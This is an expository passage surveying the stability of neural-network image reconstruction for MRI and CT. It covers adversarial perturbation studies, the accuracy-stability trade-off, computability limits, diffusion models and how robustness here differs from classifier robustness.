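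Choi gives a similar example for a change over time. Outcomes originally have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the sensor adds noise of variance 1. Later, the average reading rises from 0 to 2. The average outcome has risen to 2 if the sensor is stable, but only to 1 if the relation that predicts outcomes from readings is stable. A perfect match to the new readings supports both conclusions equally.

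Repeated measurements can separate the first pair of explanations. If a sensor measures the same input twice with independent errors, the difference between the readings has twice the variance of the noise. About 200 pairs of readings are enough to estimate the noise variance to within roughly 10%. A known noise model also separates the explanations, and in medical imaging it can often be derived from the physics of the scanner. Martin and Elster's fixed ratio is a weaker substitute because someone still has to choose it.

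Repeated readings don't reveal an error that they all share. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high gives consistent readings, and a slow drift affects two readings taken a minute apart almost equally. Detecting these errors requires measuring at least a sample of inputs with a more accurate instrument, and checking new samples for as long as the sensor is in use.

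## Tests of image reconstruction from noisy measurements

A medical scanner is a sensor that records less than the whole image, so even a perfect reading leaves part of the picture undetermined. Working back from the readings to the image is an inverse problem:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the true image, A is a known matrix that describes the scanner, y is the list of measurements and e is the noise. An MRI scanner measures Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. A CT scanner measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body. Taking fewer measurements makes an MRI scan faster and lowers the radiation dose of a CT scan.

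Robustness is easier to define in image reconstruction than in classification. The admissible perturbations are plausible scanner errors, usually with L_2 norm at most η. The score is the distance between the reconstructed image and the true one, so there is no need to judge whether a label still applies. The uncertain input is the image, and the part that the measurement operator A does not record is an obvious possible cause when a reconstruction is wrong.

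### A scanner for two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner records only their sum. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a reading of 1, and no single reconstruction can be closer than about 0.71 to both. Their difference, (1, −1), gives a reading of zero, so adding it to an image doesn't change the reading. The kernel of A is the set of all such changes.

If the scanner responds slightly more to the second pixel and records x₁ + 1.01x₂, the readings are 1 and 1.01, so without noise a method can tell the images apart. But a method that recovers both exactly must change its output by 1.41 when the reading changes by 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 141. Noise of 0.01 is enough to make it return the wrong image.

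If a method recovers two images x and x′ with an error of at most δ each, the same argument gives

Lipschitz constant ≥ ( |x − x′| − 2δ ) / |A(x − x′)|

Accepting an error of 0.1 lowers the minimum from 141 to 121, and accepting 0.7 lowers it to 1.4. A method can therefore be stable here only if it loses most of the detail.

The conflict disappears if only one of the two images can occur. For example, if the two pixels are always equal, dividing the reading by 2.01 gives the right value for both. Classical methods rely on such assumptions. Of the images that fit the measurements to within η, total variation minimisation picks the one with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels. For images with few edges and suitable measurements, the reconstruction error is provably at most a constant times η.

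### Instabilities in six networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six networks that other researchers developed for MRI and CT. They searched for tiny perturbations that did as much damage as possible. They also added small visible details, such as card symbols and letters, to see whether the networks would reproduce them. Finally, they gave most of the networks more measurements than in training. A dash in the table means that the article itself describes no result.

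| Network | Measurements in training | Tiny perturbations | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | 60% | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | 33% | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better images |
| MRI-VN | 15% | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
| DAGAN (MRI) | 20% | – | Blurred | Worse images |
| Med 50 (CT) | 50 lines | Clear artefacts | – | Worse images |
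| Ell 50 (CT) | 50 lines | – | Lost | Much worse images |

The smallest perturbation of Deep MRI was invisible, but it produced false structures that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. Larger ones distorted the image so badly that a doctor would have rejected it. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol added to a brain scan gradually disappeared as the perturbation grew. Ell 50 failed to reproduce letters, which is less surprising because it was trained only on pictures of ellipses.

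An earlier version of the study, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), gives the objective of the search. For a network f and a perturbation r of the image, one version maximises

½|f(y + Ar) − f(y)|² − (λ/2)|r|²

by gradient ascent. The second term keeps r small without setting a fixed budget. The artefacts didn't depend on hitting one exact perturbation, since one of them remained when the team added random noise a quarter as long as the perturbation.

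A classical method based on sparsity, which assumes that a few large coefficients describe the image, reconstructed good images from the same perturbed data. Antun and colleagues concluded that the instability came from the networks, not the reconstruction problem. However, they had designed the perturbations for the networks, and as with classifiers, a perturbation designed for one model is a weak test of another.

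### Networks as robust as a classical method

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked the classical method too. They trained more than 25 networks on tasks that ranged from artificial signals to real knee scans, and searched for the error e that solves

maximise |Rec(Ax + e) − x| subject to |e| ≤ η

where Rec is the reconstruction method. Total variation minimisation has no simple formula to differentiate, so they wrote out the steps of its solver and computed the gradient through all of them.

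In every task, some networks were at least as robust to these attacks as total variation minimisation. Under moderate or heavy random noise, the networks did better. For pictures of ellipses measured as in MRI, the networks' errors were almost invisible until the perturbation reached about 3% of the norm of the measurements. At 8%, false ellipses appeared. Total variation minimisation produced the same ellipses from the same perturbed measurements, so the attack had evidently added them to the measurements.

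Noise in training made a large difference. Genzel and colleagues trained the same network to reconstruct handwritten digits with and without random noise in the measurements. Without the noise, the reconstruction error rose sharply when the adversarial perturbation reached about 15%. They compare training on noiseless data to an "inverse crime", a term for testing a method on simulated data that fit its model too closely.

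Training with noise makes reconstruction more stable by discouraging the network from adding details that the measurements can't support. Consider the two-pixel scanner that records x₁ + 1.01x₂. If the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common in training and the readings carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the network can hardly distinguish them. For readings near 1, the answer with the lowest average squared error is then close to (0.5, 0.5). The slope of the reconstruction there falls from 141 to about 0.35, but the error on each image rises from 0 to about 0.71.

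### Explanations for the disagreement

The experiment on digits varied only the training noise, so it is good evidence that noiseless training can make a network unstable. But noiseless training doesn't fully explain the results of Antun and colleagues, because AUTOMAP was trained on noisy measurements and was still unstable. The amount of noise, the architecture or some other difference must also matter.

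The choice of baseline explains more of the disagreement about classical methods. When Genzel and colleagues attacked total variation minimisation directly, its reconstructions also lost fine detail and developed artefacts. If anything, their comparison favoured the classical method, because they tuned it to each noise level. They also had to shorten its solver to compute the gradients, so a better attack might have degraded its reconstructions more. Both groups' attacks can miss worse perturbations, so neither study proves that any network is stable.

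Antun and colleagues judged the results mainly by inspecting images, whereas Genzel and colleagues also measured the relative error over the whole image. That measure can hide an important mistake. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, a false spot of 10 by 10 pixels that a doctor might read as a tumour contributes a relative error of only 3.1% if it is wrong by the image's root-mean-square brightness.

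The pattern of measurements also affects robustness. For knee scans, Genzel and colleagues first recorded 17% of the Fourier coefficients, along lines through the centre. When they instead recorded about 23%, in parallel lines, both a network and total variation minimisation became easier to attack because more of the visible structure lay close to the kernel.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training one architecture at several noise levels and running both attacks on it and on the classical method. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) notes that most published work favours classical methods but that there is no consensus, and cites a study in which both kinds of method were vulnerable. Its own attack, which adds a chosen false detail to the reconstruction, succeeded against two standard kinds of network, U-Net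 and E2E-VarNet. This kind of attack usefully complements one that maximises the average error, because it targets small false structures that the average can hide.

### The accuracy-stability trade-off

The two-pixel argument applies to any pair of images whose difference A barely records. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) proved that any method that recovers both images well must be unstable near their measurements, and becomes more unstable as its accuracy improves. The same holds if it recovers one image well and the other badly. The theorem covers every reconstruction method, including classical ones. But it applies only where such a pair exists among the images that the method recovers, so it doesn't imply that every accurate network is unstable. If the training set contains such a pair, pushing the training error towards zero makes the network unstable.

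A stable method can also invent details. Suppose a method for the two-pixel scanner always returns the reading as the first pixel and 0 as the second. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and it recovers (1, 0) perfectly. Given the image (0, 1), it returns (1.01, 0), with the bright pixel in the wrong place. Gottschling and colleagues call a false but realistic detail a hallucination. Suppose a method with Lipschitz constant L recovers an image containing some detail to within δ, and the detail changes the measurements by at most δ. They proved that the method will add the detail when it reconstructs the same image without it, with an error of at most (1 + 2L)δ.

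One test used a network trained to recover a brain scan with two added pictures, a cartoon mouse and a thumb. The mouse lay in the kernel of the measurement operator A, so it had no effect on the measurements, while the thumb had a clear effect. Given measurements of the brain without either picture, the network added the mouse to its reconstruction but not the thumb.

According to another theorem in the paper, random noise also has a nonzero probability of triggering such failures. That probability could be tiny, so the theorem alone does not show that patients are at risk. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary Gaussian noise made Deep MRI remove a feature from an image.

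The trade-off matters less when the measurements are very noisy, because high accuracy cannot be achieved then. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) shows that networks can be very robust relative to the noise level in such cases.

### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Even when an accurate and stable network exists, it may be impossible to compute. Suppose the two-pixel scanner records x₁ + (1 + t)x₂, and the correct image is defined as the one with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂| among those that fit the reading. For a reading of 1, this image is (1, 0) if t is slightly negative and almost exactly (0, 1) if t is slightly positive. In both cases, a simple, stable network gives the correct image for every reading by multiplying the reading by a fixed pair of numbers.

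The difficulty is choosing between the two networks. An algorithm can read only a finite number of digits of t before it must choose a network. If t is zero, it reads 0.000…, but those digits also fit a tiny positive t and a tiny negative one, whose correct answers are 1.41 apart. Whatever network it chooses will therefore be wrong by at least about 0.7 in one of those cases.

In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved that barriers of this kind exist even for well-conditioned problems. For any whole number K above 2, some problems have stable and accurate networks, but no training algorithm can find one correct to K digits with probability above one half. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but may need an arbitrarily large amount of training data, while K − 2 digits are possible with a limited amount. The barrier hardly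 matters for medical images if K is 10, because eight correct digits are more than enough, but it could matter a great deal if K is 3, because limited data would then guarantee only one digit.

The result concerns specially constructed problems and doesn't show that a particular scanner's reconstruction problem is one of them. The computation is also possible under some conditions. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) describes one, sparsity in levels, which means that only a few coefficients are large at each scale of detail. An algorithm can then construct an accurate and stable network, called FIRENET. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a different limit, that no algorithm can find weights that exactly minimise the loss for a certain shallow network. This is less serious for reconstruction, because other weights may compute almost the same function.

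### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A diffusion model can reconstruct an image by sampling a realistic image that fits the measurements. For the scanner that records only the sum, an ideal model would return (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) half the time, so half of its images would be wrong even though all of them would look right. Repeated sampling would at least show that both images fit the measurements, which can't be seen from a single sample.

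Stability also needs a different test here, one that compares the distribution of images before and after a perturbation. Comparing two single draws could make ordinary random variation look like instability. With the slightly uneven scanner and a noise level of 0.1, changing the reading by 0.01 changes the probability of each image by only 0.25 percentage points. But if the model's random numbers are fixed, its output has to switch from one image to the other at some reading, and near that reading a tiny perturbation changes the whole image.

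When its random numbers are fixed, a diffusion model is a function from measurements to images, so the theorems of Gottschling and colleagues apply to it. Gottschling and colleagues also point to earlier generative models that added lipstick to a man's face and eyes on top of sunglasses. Neither U-Net nor E2E-VarNet is a diffusion model, so the 2026 attack on them doesn't show how often diffusion models make comparable mistakes in medical scans.

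### Differences from classification

The kernel does not explain adversarial examples in ordinary photographs, because a classifier receives every pixel. The bound on the Lipschitz constant also applies to classifiers, but it is mild when classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10. So this trade-off, unlike the one that Tsipras and colleagues proved for classification, does not imply that perturbations within the usual budgets must cause errors.

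A classifier's answer must also change abruptly at some inputs, whereas a reconstruction can change gradually with the measurements. This may be why training with random noise worked so well for Genzel and colleagues, although it gives classifiers little protection against attacks. In both fields, training can fail to find good networks that exist. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for many simple classification problems, training a network with a fixed architecture produces an inaccurate or unstable one, although accurate and stable networks exist. The theorem leaves open whether a method that adapts the architecture to the problem could find them.

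In medicine, a classifier may make the diagnosis from the reconstructed image. Genzel and colleagues built a small version of such a system, which reconstructed handwritten digits from 300 measurements and then classified them. Small perturbations had almost no effect, but those above a certain size reduced accuracy to zero, even though the digit in their example, a 9, was still easy to recognise in the reconstructions. The same happened when total variation minimisation produced the images, so a stable reconstruction does not make the subsequent classifier robust.
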